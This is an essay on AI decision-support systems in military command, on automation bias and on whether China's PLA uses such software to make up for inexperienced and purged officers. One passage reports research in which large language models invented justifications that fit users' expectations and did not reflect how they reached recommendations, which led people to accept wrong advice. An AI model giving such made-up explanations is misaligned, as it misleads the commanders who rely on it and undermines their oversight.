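# AI decision support for military command and the risk of over-automation where officers lack experience

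## What do AI decision-support systems do, and what does experience add to command?

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to help a person decide, by collecting, interpreting or ranking information, or by proposing actions. Armed forces have had simpler decision aids for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024) explain in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that these older aids followed fixed rules. For example, a program might calculate an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and the same figures would always give the same answer. Newer systems learn patterns from large amounts of data, and developers offer them for work ranging from reading satellite images to drafting plans.

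Governments want AI decision-support systems for different reasons. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) collected statements from several military powers in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. The American statement focuses on better and faster decisions, while a Russian one lists "completely eliminating the influence of the human factor" among the benefits. China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) has asked developers for a decision-making model for battalion and company command.

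Battalion and company commanders are fairly junior, so the experience of the people using the software matters. An officer with twenty years of command can check a machine's proposal against their own judgment, but one who has never fought, or never led a unit of that size, may not have the judgment to do so. Whether machine analysis can make up for this lack of judgment depends on what the software does in a headquarters and what experience contributes there.

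### From report to order

The US Army plans in seven steps, which its 1997 field manual *Staff Organization and Operations* lists as receipt of mission; mission analysis; course of action development, analysis, comparison and approval; and orders production. A course of action is one candidate plan that a staff prepares for a commander to compare with others. The steps have not changed since, and a planning guide from The Lightning Press, a commercial publisher of military handbooks, lists the same seven.

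Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to seize a river crossing within two days. The brigade's staff receives drone video of the far bank, intercepted radio traffic, a patrol's account of the road, and fuel and ammunition reports from subordinate units. It has to turn all this into a picture of the ground, the enemy and the brigade itself, and much of the work is clerical. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes American units that keep essential data in slides and in spreadsheets they designed themselves, and supply reports with a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Software can take in this information, link reports about the same object and keep the picture up to date.

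Next, the intelligence section interprets the information. A column of vehicles on the far bank may be a reinforcement or the start of a withdrawal, and the section has to say which it thinks more likely. A system can flag unusual patterns and rank the threats. The operations staff then drafts courses of action, perhaps a rush for the bridge, a night crossing upstream, or a feint at one place with the main effort at another. Software can also draft options, match available units and weapons to tasks, and simulate how the enemy might respond. Once the commander has chosen, it can write the orders in the required format and send them.

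Software suits some of these jobs better than others. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine each stage of the 72-hour cycle in which American air planners prepare a day of missions. They expect large gains in allocating aircraft across missions, which resembles a parcel company's routing problem, and in writing the long, rigidly formatted tasking order. They expect less in matching weapons to targets, where software can assemble what planners need to know about weapons, aircraft and crews but, in their view, cannot replace the planners' judgment. The tools they describe are proposals, so these are informed estimates rather than trial results.

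The commander still chooses, but only from the options that reach him. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, gives an example. An analyst asks a system to find targets. The system combines intercepted communications, satellite images and civilians' social media posts into a ranked list, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each entry. The analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, he asks again, this time only for options with aircraft already in the area, and the new option involves a munition with a larger blast radius. The officers then weigh the greater danger to civilians against the chance that the target escapes. People make every choice in this example, but the software determines which candidates appear, in what order and with which numbers, and a person may never look at a target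 far down the list. Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that such systems structure the decision before a human becomes involved.

An essay in E-International Relations (2022) argues that a decision is the output of a process, so changing the process can change the decision even if the person deciding keeps full authority. Its example is the "decision point", a moment that planners foresee and for which they specify in advance which events should lead to which choice. If software determines whether those events have happened, it affects whether and when the commander faces the choice.

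Human staffs do this too. A chief of staff who drops a weak option before the briefing has shaped the decision, but the commander can ask him why and, after some months together, probably knows what sort of plan he favours. The commander can also ask a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) for its reasons, but the answer is less reliable. Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such models made up justifications that fitted the user's expectations but did not reflect how the model had reached its recommendation. They also cite evidence that explanations of this kind lead people to accept more wrong recommendations.

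### Detecting objects, reading reports, predicting people

Nadibaidze and colleagues sort decision-support systems by function into descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems. Sorting them by input and task is more useful for understanding the role of experience, because input and task largely determine whether anyone can check the output.

Some systems detect objects in sensor data such as drone video or satellite images, which was the original purpose of the American Project Maven. A detection, such as a tank in an image, is either right or wrong, and a second sensor or a trained observer can often check it. The main danger is context shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those in which it is used. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model trained to find flooded buildings in images of Houston, which would not necessarily work in Germany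 or Russia because the landscape looks different there.

Other systems draw on human reports, such as patrol accounts, intercepted conversations, supply returns and messages between headquarters. American forces increasingly use chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis on deployments, according to *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025), a notice from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The person reporting may be mistaken, late or lying, and the model may then misread the report or add something that was never in it. A unit with poor communications sends little, while a single busy sensor can send so much that it gets more weight than it deserves. An experienced reader takes into account who wrote a report and what the writer could have seen from where he stood, but a smooth summary can leave out those details.

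A third group predicts what people will do, or infers from their behaviour who they are. The US National Security Agency's Skynet program reportedly scored people in Pakistan on their phone records to find couriers for terrorist groups. Developers also propose to forecast unrest, enemy preparations for war and the chance that a given course of action will succeed. Probasco and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting. Meteorologists have good instruments, long records and physical laws, and still forecast reliably only a week or so ahead. People are harder to predict because nobody can observe intentions directly, past uprisings number in the hundreds at most, and an adversary hides what matters most. A troop movement may even be a signal, an action or statement meant to convey one state's intentions to another, in which case its meaning depends partly on what the sender wants the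 other side to believe.

More data can reduce some kinds of uncertainty but not all. Enough coin tosses will show that heads comes up half the time, but not how the next toss will land. CSET places "What will the enemy do?" among the questions whose uncertainty no system can remove. The wording of a system's output therefore matters. An officer who is told "There is a 90% chance of an uprising" has little to check. If the system instead reports that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same three indicators, the officer can ask whether the indicators are present and whether the past cases resemble the current one.

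Commercial products often combine all these tasks. Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations in which a product serves as an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, generates courses of action and sends commands to an uncrewed vehicle, all in one conversation. They expect operators to use such a product for tasks on which nobody has tested it.

None of these systems is in itself an autonomous weapon, which, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A decision-support system gives its output to a person and need not be connected to any weapon, though it can work together with an autonomous one. Not everyone accepts this distinction. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) defines AI-enabled autonomous weapons by whether AI takes part in targeting,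 advising or decision-making, which would include many advisory systems. American policy is narrower. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but, according to Rosen and Anderson-Samways, not decision support.

### What experience supplies

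The most influential account of how experienced commanders decide comes from firefighting. In the mid-1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and two colleagues interviewed 26 fireground commanders, who averaged 23 years of experience, about 156 decisions in difficult incidents. The researchers expected the commanders to compare two options. *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1986) reported signs of this at fewer than 12% of the decision points. Usually the commander recognized a familiar type of fire, and a suitable action came to mind with it.

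Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. The commander recognises the situation, starts with the first plausible option and imagines whether it would work in this particular building. He acts if it would, but if he finds a flaw he tries to repair the plan, and he turns to the next option only if that fails. Klein (2008) later wrote that researchers working separately, with groups including Navy commanders and leaders of small Army units, had come to similar conclusions.

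Recognition-based planning, which builds on one early option, looks almost like the opposite of the seven-step procedure, in which a staff prepares and compares several courses of action. In a Swedish Army experiment, division-level planning groups that built on one early option worked about 20 percent faster than groups using the standard procedure, and their plans were somewhat better adapted to the situation. But this approach depends on planners recognising something familiar in the situation. *The 7-Step Model*, a US Army study, recommends that the Army adopt a recognition-based method and keep teaching the full procedure to junior leaders, because experience and familiarity with the situation determine which method is suitable.

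Armies already use procedure to compensate for inexperience, but it does so only partly. The Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process* lists the experience, expertise and judgment of the commander and staff among the inputs to the first step. The US Army's *Military Decision-Making Process*, a handbook issued after poor planning in training exercises, similarly states that the process works only with an involved commander and a staff that has mastered it. If software drafts the options, officers still need experience before that step, to recognise what kind of situation they face, and after it, to think the proposed plan through and find where it would fail.

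### How far war and exercises teach judgment

Experience does not always produce good judgment. Daniel Kahneman, who spent much of his career demonstrating the errors of intuition, once assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He was sure he could tell who would do well, and he remained confident even after results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. He and Klein held opposing views of expertise, but when they later examined where they disagreed, they found that they mostly agreed.

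Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, set two conditions for trusting an intuition. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning that what a person can notice is stably related to what happens next. The person must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, clear feedback. The second condition depends on the first, because experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable (Larrick and Feiler, *Expertise in Decision Making*). An expert's confidence is no guide to whether either condition holds.

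Kahneman and Klein class warfare and poker as environments that are uncertain but highly valid, because the best moves reliably improve the odds. This seems right for much of tactics. In most wars, a column on a narrow road is vulnerable and a tired company moves slowly. It is less convincing for judging what an enemy government intends. The same article treats long-term political forecasting as close to hopeless, and cites research in which highly educated experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. It also cites an earlier review of professions that placed photo interpreters among those who develop real expertise and intelligence analysts among those who perform poorly. This split is close to the one between detecting objects and predicting people, which is where software is weakest and long experience does not help much either.

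Feedback is the harder condition for soldiers to meet. A commander learns within hours whether his attack took the hill, but he may not learn why. The enemy may have been out of ammunition, or may have wanted him to take it. Most officers also see few battles or none, whereas a fire chief sees many fires in a career. Exercises can supply the repetition, and umpires can explain a result on the same day. Such practice is worth taking seriously, since the fireground commanders also built their stock of patterns from both virtual and real experience.

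Officers in an exercise, however, learn the regularities that its designers put into it. If the opposing force always fights by the manual, they learn to beat an enemy that fights that way. Kahneman and Klein borrow the term "wicked" for environments in which feedback teaches the wrong lesson. Their example is an early twentieth-century physician who often suspected that patients were about to develop typhoid, and checked by feeling their tongues with unwashed hands. His predictions kept coming true because he was infecting the patients. Similarly, an exercise that the home side is bound to win may make a bad plan look sound.

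Combat veterans are also vulnerable to context shift, when a situation differs from those they learned from. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who met a fire in a skyscraper whose structural supports had lost their heat shielding, which no earlier fire had taught them to expect. An officer who has fought only guerrillas could face the same problem in a war at sea. A real expert may sense, as a novice cannot, that a case fits no familiar type and calls for slower thought.

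### Four kinds of experience

"Inexperienced" can mean several things, and writers on military AI do not always say which they mean. Officers gain combat experience by being in a fight, where they learn how fear, exhaustion and failed communications change what a unit can do. Command experience comes from being responsible for a unit's decisions, and an officer can gain much of it in peacetime by running a staff and finding out which subordinates report honestly. Technical knowledge means understanding how weapons, sensors and software work in general. Familiarity with a particular AI system means knowing where that system tends to go wrong.

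An officer may have any of these without the rest. An officer promoted from sergeant may have seen heavy fighting but never directed a staff. A general may have commanded for thirty years, all in peacetime. A young captain with a computer science degree may be able to explain how a neural network learns but not notice that a plan sends tired troops across open ground at noon. Kahneman and Klein call such uneven skill "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm in most professions. They add that both the experts and the people observing them find it hard to tell where the skill ends.

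Familiarity with the system is the easiest of the four to supply. Probasco and colleagues recommend that forces train and formally qualify operators on decision-support systems through classroom study and practical work, with stricter exams where lives are at stake. They also want units to be certified regularly, since the conditions in which the software is used change. Such training can teach an officer that a detector performs badly in fog, but it can hardly teach him what an enemy battalion usually does after losing a bridge.

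### Automation bias, over-automation and substitution

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. An intelligence officer shows it if he reports an enemy company in a village because the screen marks one there, although a patrol has just walked through and found the place empty. Both veterans and novices can make this mistake. An override is a person's rejection of a machine's recommendation. More overrides alone would not be enough to fix the problem, since the person may be wrong to reject the recommendation.

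Over-automation means giving a system more of a decision than its reliability or its users' ability to check it can justify. The fault usually lies with whoever designed the procedure. A headquarters that sent troops into a city whenever software forecast unrest from social media would be over-automating, even with an alert officer at the screen. Posts are poor evidence of what people will do, and the officer would have no independent way to test the forecast.

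Substitution is the use of machine analysis to replace judgment that officers lack, rather than to supplement judgment they have. The software may be the same in both cases. A new battalion commander who has never planned a river crossing is substituting if he adopts the machine's plan because he cannot form his own. An experienced commander reads the same plan, notices that the approach road will not carry heavy vehicles, and changes it.

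Replacing human judgment with an algorithm can be reasonable. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology, that compared human judgment with mechanical prediction. The mechanical method did better in 63 studies, the two did about equally well in 65, and human judgment did better in 8. They describe lending as a complete success, where algorithms have largely replaced loan officers in approving personal loans and made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer. But a bank has many similar past loans, a clear measure of failure when a borrower defaults, and conditions that change slowly, all of which Kahneman and Klein list among the requirements for building a useful algorithm. A military staff planning a crossing against a particular enemy has few comparable cases, an enemy who is trying to change the conditions, and often no agreed measure of which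 plan was best.

They also require that an algorithm that substitutes for human judgment stay under human supervision, so that someone monitors its performance and notices when the environment has changed. A bank will eventually see such a change in its default rate, but in a headquarters an officer may have to recognize, before the battle, that the situation is no longer the kind the software was built for. This makes the requirement especially hard to meet for a command short of experienced officers.

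## Why is China's military the case most often discussed?

Few large militaries have as much interest in decision-support software and as little recent combat experience as China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). It has not fought a major war since 1979. Its leaders have made AI an official part of their plans to modernize it, which they describe in three phases: machinery, then digital networks, and now intelligentization, the PLA's term for building AI into its operations and decision-making.

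China's military also gets attention for practical reasons. The PLA publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and its newspaper prints frequent articles about AI and command, so outsiders have material to study. Much of the research in English comes from Washington, where officials regard China as their main military rival. The amount of attention is therefore poor evidence that the problem is worse in China than elsewhere.

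### The argument in Foreign Affairs

*China's AI Arsenal*, a Foreign Affairs article by three CSET researchers (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul, 2026), gives the clearest statement of the worry. They write that China's political and military leaders "do not trust the PLA's chain of command" and fear that a fast-moving war would overwhelm it. AI decision-support systems could help those leaders anticipate an adversary's movements and potentially make up for their limited battlefield experience. They argue that the US military requires judgment by well-trained, experienced people, whereas the PLA "may be tempted" to use decision-support systems "as alternatives to its weak, inexperienced officer corps". They add that relying too heavily on the systems' analysis could lead the PLA to misread military and diplomatic signals.

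Others have repeated the claim in slightly different forms. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, quotes the phrase as "weak and inexperienced" and says the leadership does not "fully" trust the chain of command. The original states the distrust plainly as fact, but describes substituting software for officers' judgment only as a temptation. The article does not report a case in which the PLA did this.

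The argument holds only if PLA officers are short of judgment, their leaders think so, and those leaders respond by buying software that decides for officers rather than by training them. The last step is the least certain. Bresnick and colleagues themselves mention that PLA officers and soldiers train with AI that simulates battlefields and models an opponent's behaviour. This is close to the opposite of replacing human judgment, since the training is meant to give people judgment they can use without the machine.

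The contrast with the United States is also weaker than it looks, because the American standard, in Directive 3000.09, does not cover decision support. American forces are buying similar tools, including Thunderforge for joint planning and the Maven Smart System for targeting. The difference Bresnick and colleagues find is that the PLA wants a wider range of tools, including systems to identify foreign populations' political views, predict social unrest and manipulate how adversaries think and decide.

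### What the PLA asked companies to build

The article draws on *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a longer study that the same three researchers published a month earlier. The study covers more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA issued between January 2023 and December 2024. Almost all were procurement announcements, advance notices of planned purchases, requests for quotations or open tenders. The PLA posted them to attract bids from Chinese companies, especially those that had not worked for it before.

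The researchers started with a larger collection of procurement documents. To select those about AI, they used a list of keywords and a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which classified each document using a standard prompt. They then used the model to translate the selected documents into English and extract the main details, and checked a subset of its output. Finally, they read a large part of the collection themselves, consulting the Chinese text, and analysed the requests that concerned command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance or targeting.

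Many of the 9,000 "AI-related" requests have nothing to do with advising commanders, because the definition includes collecting or labelling data and hardware that may enable AI, such as specialised chips. Probasco and colleagues do not count how many asked for decision support. Some documents were too vague to classify and others covered several tasks, so the researchers describe themes and mention where requests seemed to cluster. They quote individual requests without identifying them, because the documents are no longer online and their contents are sensitive. Other researchers cannot look up the sources, though they can ask Probasco and colleagues for them.

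At the strategic level, the PLA wanted software to gather news, social media and business data and use them to predict social unrest, political tensions and natural disasters. One request was for a system to tabulate the time, place and circumstances of certain events and predict "the future direction of such events". Another described several large models working together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. At least one was for software to help commanders at the operational level, who direct whole campaigns, plan a response to "major international and domestic events".

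The PLA asked for networks that link reconnaissance with supporting fire, automatic matching of intelligence from several sources about the same location, and a way to control more than 80 airborne assets at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Most of the targeting requests were for finding, identifying and tracking objects on land, at sea or in space, and a few were for assessing damage after a strike. Other requests covered routine staff work, such as translating English and Ukrainian documents and compiling weekly and monthly reports.

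Only some of this bears on whether software would substitute for officers' experience. An experienced staff would want software that detects submarines in sonar recordings as much as an inexperienced one would, because nobody has time to listen to every recording. The forecasting tools are more relevant because they would take over part of the judgment about what other people will do, the kind of task where software is least dependable. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* reports the most relevant example, the PLA's request for a decision-making model for battalion and company command.

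The study also leaves most requests for AI in education and training to later publications. This omission matters here because those requests would show whether the PLA is spending on software to train officers' judgment, as well as on software to automate their decisions.

Most of the requests had small budgets, and many set deadlines of three to six months. None was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign that the PLA is trying out many prototypes cheaply and does not expect each one to succeed. Many requests also required bidders to have been in business for at least three years, which shut out some of the newest firms.

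A request shows that some office in the PLA wanted a product, but not that a company delivered one, that it worked, or that any headquarters uses it. Probasco and colleagues write that measuring adoption was beyond the scope of their study and that they have no information on how well the systems perform. They also saw only unclassified documents, so the PLA's most important command systems may be missing from the collection.

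### The evidence that leaders distrust their officers

The Georgetown study states its claim about officers more firmly in its opening summary than in its findings. The summary says the PLA views decision-support systems as "a means of compensating for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps". The findings say the PLA "may be particularly interested" in such systems because it lacks trust in its officers' decision-making skills. The endnote to this more cautious sentence cites one source, Bresnick's own December 2024 article in Foreign Affairs. CSET's *The Obstacles to China's AI Power* (2024), a short notice of that article, says it discusses China's push for military AI and the obstacles it faces.

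So the claim about distrust does not come from the 9,000 requests. None of the requests quoted in the study mentions the quality of officers. The claim could still be right, and Bresnick has reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare. But the same claim appears in the study, in Foreign Affairs and in Lim's essay, and a reader who sees all three may mistake it for three separate findings.

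The Foreign Policy Research Institute (2025), a think tank in Philadelphia, also argued that China has turned to AI as a substitute for combat experience, using detailed wargames, predictive models and algorithm-driven planning. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* raises the separate possibility that leaders might seek AI-enabled command as a way round potential disloyalty if corruption persists among senior officers.

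A leader who doubts his officers' skill wants software that advises them, while one who doubts their loyalty wants software that monitors them or lets him command with fewer of them. The procurement study contains some evidence of monitoring. One request was for a tool to screen the online activity of thousands of people, who Probasco and colleagues think may have been PLA personnel. In public, at least, the PLA does not accept that software can take over from officers. Articles in PLA Daily, the official newspaper of China's Central Military Commission, maintain that the human commander keeps the final decision.

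### Officers without a war

A soldier who was 20 during China's 1979 war against Vietnam would be 67 in 2026, so hardly anyone still serving can have fought in it. Zhang Youxia, until recently the PLA's top general, was its most senior officer with combat experience, according to Okezone's *Pembersihan Militer Tiongkok, Jenderal Senior Sekutu Dekat Xi Jinping Ikut Dicopot* (2026). The Foreign Policy Research Institute says this inexperience raises doubts about whether the PLA can carry out modern joint operations (in which several services fight under one command), hold its units together under fire and adapt when events don't go to plan.

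China's long peace means that PLA officers lack combat experience, but it does not show that they judge badly. The PLA's self-criticism addresses their judgment more directly. For about a decade, its official press has used the slogan "five incapables" for commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand what their superiors intend, make operational decisions, deploy their troops or deal with the unexpected. Vendors of decision-support systems promise help with most of these tasks, which may be part of the systems' appeal. But the slogan is limited evidence, because the PLA applies it to "some" commanders without giving numbers and uses it to make officers train harder.

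How much such failings matter depends on the kind of war the PLA plans to fight. Pentagon assessments cited by Probasco and colleagues describe a "core operational concept" in which the PLA uses AI to find weak points in an enemy's network of sensors, headquarters and weapons, and then strikes them. Commanders would have to make quick decisions while combining ships, aircraft, missiles and cyber units, which would demand more of them than only holding a border.

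PLA commanders share authority with political commissars, who answer for the party's control of the troops. This structure adds a difficulty that training cannot remove. Larry Wortzel, an American specialist on the PLA, told The Washington Times (2025) that the arrangement "may hinder rapid AI decision making". An AI system that produces a plan in two minutes saves little time if the commander and commissar must then agree on it.

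Outsiders cannot easily check any of this against results from exercises. According to Lim, the Central Military Commission warned against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results" in disciplinary regulations it issued at the end of 2025. Presumably these practices are common enough that the leadership saw a need for rules against them.

### The purges

The removal of senior officers is much better documented than their skill. In *The Purges Within China's Military Are Even Deeper Than You Think*, Lin, Hart and colleagues (2026) describe a database they built at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. It lists 101 generals and lieutenant generals, 36 of whom the authorities have officially purged since 2022. The other 65 are missing or may have lost their posts, which the researchers inferred from their absence from important meetings where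 they were expected. Absence is an imperfect sign of removal. Wang Qiang, who led one of the five theatre commands (the regional headquarters that would run a war), went missing and then reappeared, although someone else later got his job.

The losses are heaviest at the top. Of the 47 PLA leaders who were generals in 2022 or rose to three-star positions afterwards, 41 have been purged or possibly purged, though some had already retired. Singh's *How Xi Jinping's sweeping military purge echoed* quotes Suyash Desai, who worked on the CSIS study, as giving a lower figure of "over 55%" of leaders at three-star rank and above.

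Of the officers still in service when they fell from power, 61 percent came from the PLA's operational side rather than its political side. The Joint Staff Department, which handles combat planning and joint training, lost its chief and four deputies. In February 2026, Lin and colleagues looked at 52 key posts and found that only 11 had a regular holder, while 23 had acting officers, about 12 seemed to be empty, and six had no information available.

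It is harder to establish whether this has made the PLA worse at its work. Lin and colleagues found that its routine activity in the Taiwan Strait, in the South China Sea and near Japan increased in 2025. But the PLA was slower to launch large exercises around Taiwan. In 2024 it launched two within three or four days of the events that provoked them. In April 2025, after the purge of several leaders of the Eastern Theatre Command, which faces Taiwan, it took 19 days. The command did not announce a name for that exercise until its second day, and the PLA classed it as a drill rather than a full exercise. By December the command had a new leader, and the next exercise was more like those of 2024, though it still came 12 days after the arms sale that prompted it.

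Joint exercises with Russia fell from 14 in 2024 to six in 2025, and none of the six was a complex exercise involving more than one service. All this fits the idea that the PLA was short of people who could plan large operations. But there were only four Taiwan exercises, governments also delay shows of force for political reasons, and Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the number of exercises varies naturally from year to year.

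The high command was still mostly empty in the autumn of 2026. In January the Defence Ministry had announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Joint Staff Department chief Liu Zhenli. The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026) reported that the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, expelled both men from the party and the armed forces in September. The party's Central Committee held a plenum, or full meeting, from 26 to 29 October. According to the official communiqué in HK01's *五中全會* (2026), 162 of the 205 full members attended. The plenum ratified penalties against 34 senior officials, 16 of them military, according to RTP's *China promove general responsável por combate à corrupção militar ao Politburo*.

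The plenum also promoted General Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, but it did not fill the vacancies on the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA and is chaired by Xi Jinping. NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that Zhang is the commission's only member besides Xi and that five of its seven seats are empty. Zhang led the PLA's anti-corruption body from 2018 until July 2026 and, according to Lim, has never commanded troops in the field.

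Xi has begun to rebuild at lower levels. He promoted two officers to full general in July, according to China Daily's *Xi presents orders to promote two military officers to rank of general* (2026). By August new generals led some key commands, while acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Insignia that generals wore at the plenum suggest that all five theatre commands now have a commander, but UA.News' *Likely new military command chiefs spotted at China’s plenum* cautions that Beijing has not announced these appointments and that some may be temporary.

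The Rocket Force, which controls China's conventional and nuclear missiles, shows how a purge can create inexperience even when someone fills the post. After its commander was removed in 2023, Xi brought in Wang Houbin from the navy. Wang had served for decades, but little of that can have taught him how to run a missile force. The party expelled him in October 2025, and the analyst Anushka Saxena told Singh that no successor has appeared in public since.

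For the argument in Foreign Affairs, the purges are strong evidence of distrust but weaker evidence of incompetence. PLA Daily accused Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli of political and corruption problems that threatened the party's control of the armed forces, but did not mention how well they commanded. Observers suspect that poor performance played a part in some cases, along with factional struggles and officers' personal networks. The CSIS database stops at lieutenant general because there is too little public information below that level. A decision-making model for battalions and companies would serve officers many grades lower, and the purges reveal very little about whether a PLA major can plan an attack.

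### Will the replacements be better?

According to Lim's summary, Joel Wuthnow regards the disruption as temporary and expects commanders with better credentials to arrive in the late 2020s. The December exercise off Taiwan gives this view a little support, since the Eastern Theatre Command did better once it had a permanent leader again. That leader, Yang Zhibin, is a former air force pilot who already had relevant experience as deputy commander of two other theatres.

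Most of the purged officers also had no combat experience, so the PLA lost less of it than the number of purges might imply. Lim describes Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli as the last two men at the top with substantial operational experience. With most of the others, the PLA lost long practice in running staffs, knowledge of their units and some sense of which reports to believe. Their successors can acquire all of that in peacetime, though Lin and colleagues think it could take years.

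How much new commanders learn will depend on what their exercises are like. Rob Pierce, another analyst whom Lim cites, predicts that fear of visible failure will lead to scripted exercises and inflated reports of readiness. If he is right, the commanders' confidence might grow faster than their judgment.

Wuthnow thinks the greater danger comes after the recovery, when able commanders will have less standing to push back if Xi becomes too optimistic about a war. The problem with AI would then be different, because an able officer could see that a machine's forecast was wrong but might keep quiet if it pleased the leadership, with much the same result as if he had never noticed.

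### Other forces short of experienced officers

Other armies besides China's lack experienced officers, but the kind of experience they lack differs. Ukraine's army grew several times over after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and it lost many trained officers in the fighting. Its commanders have seen more combat than almost anyone, but many rose from the ranks or came from civilian life after only short courses, and few have had time to learn the staff work of a large formation. Russia lost many junior and middle-ranking officers early in the invasion and has also filled gaps with people from shortened courses.

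The same software would therefore affect these armies differently. A Ukrainian battalion commander can usually tell whether a proposed attack would survive the drones overhead, so a program that drafts his orders supplements his own judgment. A PLA officer of the same rank may write excellent orders but have no such basis for judging a plan.

American officers have more recent combat experience than Chinese officers, which Bresnick and colleagues count as a US advantage. But much of that experience comes from Iraq and Afghanistan, where they fought insurgents who had no aircraft, warships or satellites. Few serving US officers have fought an opponent comparable to the PLA. An officer who commanded in Afghanistan, where the enemy could rarely shoot down US drones, would have to unlearn some habits to fight an enemy that can. A decision-support system trained on the records of that war would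 also lack examples of fighting such an enemy.

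## Does the Chinese military accept AI in place of commanders, and could its data support that?

The PLA's official position is that AI may assist a commander but not replace him. PLA Daily has printed this regularly since at least 2018, including the years when the PLA sought decision-support software and lost most of its high command to purges. Jaehwan Lim, who teaches international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Japan, counted how often the newspaper states this position and concluded that the newspaper gives almost no support to replacing commanders. He also argues that the purges corrupt the data any machine substitute would depend on. His argument about data matters more, though it applies to fewer systems than his essay suggests.

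### Counting the affirmations

Lim collected more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and used Chinese keywords to select roughly 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control. He searched the full texts for combinations of words. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it placed the final decision, or responsibility for it, with a human, in phrases such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop". As Lim points out, the counts measure how often the newspaper uses certain wording, because neither a reader nor an automated classifier assigned the categories.

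By this measure, 45 articles affirmed the commander's final authority in 2018 and 153 did in 2025, a 3.4-fold increase. But the paper's AI coverage also grew 2.6-fold, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the share of AI articles containing the affirmation rose only from 4.7 to 6.1 percent. At the 2018 share, the paper would have published about 117 such articles in 2025, so the growth in AI coverage accounts for roughly two thirds of the increase. Lim also reports that articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, so the affirmations grew only slightly faster than those articles did.

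So the editors have kept repeating the message as their coverage of AI expanded, and Lim's argument depends most on this point. The numbers are weaker evidence that the editors have become more insistent.

### What the newspaper's position leaves open

PLA Daily publishes nothing without official authorization. Lim accepts that its articles cannot show what officers privately believe, and he treats them as evidence of a position that the institution has approved many times and never withdrawn. He also cautions that officers may know about a problem the newspaper never mentions, since its editors may be unable to print it.

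He goes further when he writes that any substitution now under way is "being imposed" on the PLA despite its stated position. This is doubtful, because Xi's own Central Military Commission owns the newspaper. If Xi wanted the PLA to accept machines in place of commanders, the newspaper would be unlikely to keep denying it. Xi may not want this, or he may see no conflict between the PLA's stated position and its use of the software.

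Using AI in place of commanders' judgment may well be compatible with nearly everything the paper prints about final authority. According to Lim, the paper usually argues that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibility of war. This is a reason for an officer to sign the order, but an officer who cannot judge a plan can still sign it and take the blame.

The paper's individual articles are also vague about where assistance ends. One from New Year's Eve 2024, summarized in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, favours a model in which "humans plan and AI executes". It also calls for machines to analyse data and suggest possible actions, with commanders making the final decision as a safeguard against errors that nobody can trace inside the system. A program that drafts courses of action would leave the final decision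 to commanders, but it would break the rule that humans plan.

Liu Zhucheng and He Lijun's August 2026 PLA Daily story, *Can AI Be a Good Company Commander?*, defends human command for reasons that have little to do with tactical skill. It describes a role-play in a company of the 77th Group Army, where soldiers had joked about whether they would still need a company commander. An AI system played one commander and the company's political instructor, Lin, played the other. In the scenario, tired soldiers on a hard mountain march ask for ten minutes' rest. The AI checks their physiological readings, finds that they have not reached their limits and orders them on. Lin lets them stop for a few minutes and tells them about Chinese soldiers in the Korean War.

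The soldiers agreed that AI could calculate firepower and plan routes, but most thought it could not comfort a man or take responsibility in a crisis. The result was easy to predict because the organizers had required the AI to follow preset rules. Lin showed that he was better at looking after exhausted soldiers, but nobody tested whether he would have planned a better attack. Lim found that articles defend the commander in operational terms well over 20 times as often as in terms of party control, but he warns that the two overlap in the PLA and that an operational argument can serve a political purpose. The choice of a political instructor to represent human command fits that warning.

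The position is also useful in diplomacy. In March 2026 a spokesman for China's Defence Ministry called for human primacy in military AI when asked about American use of the technology against Venezuela and Iran. A government that criticizes its rival for letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions has a reason to keep its own newspaper consistent with that criticism, regardless of how its military headquarters use AI.

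### Writers who expect machines to decide

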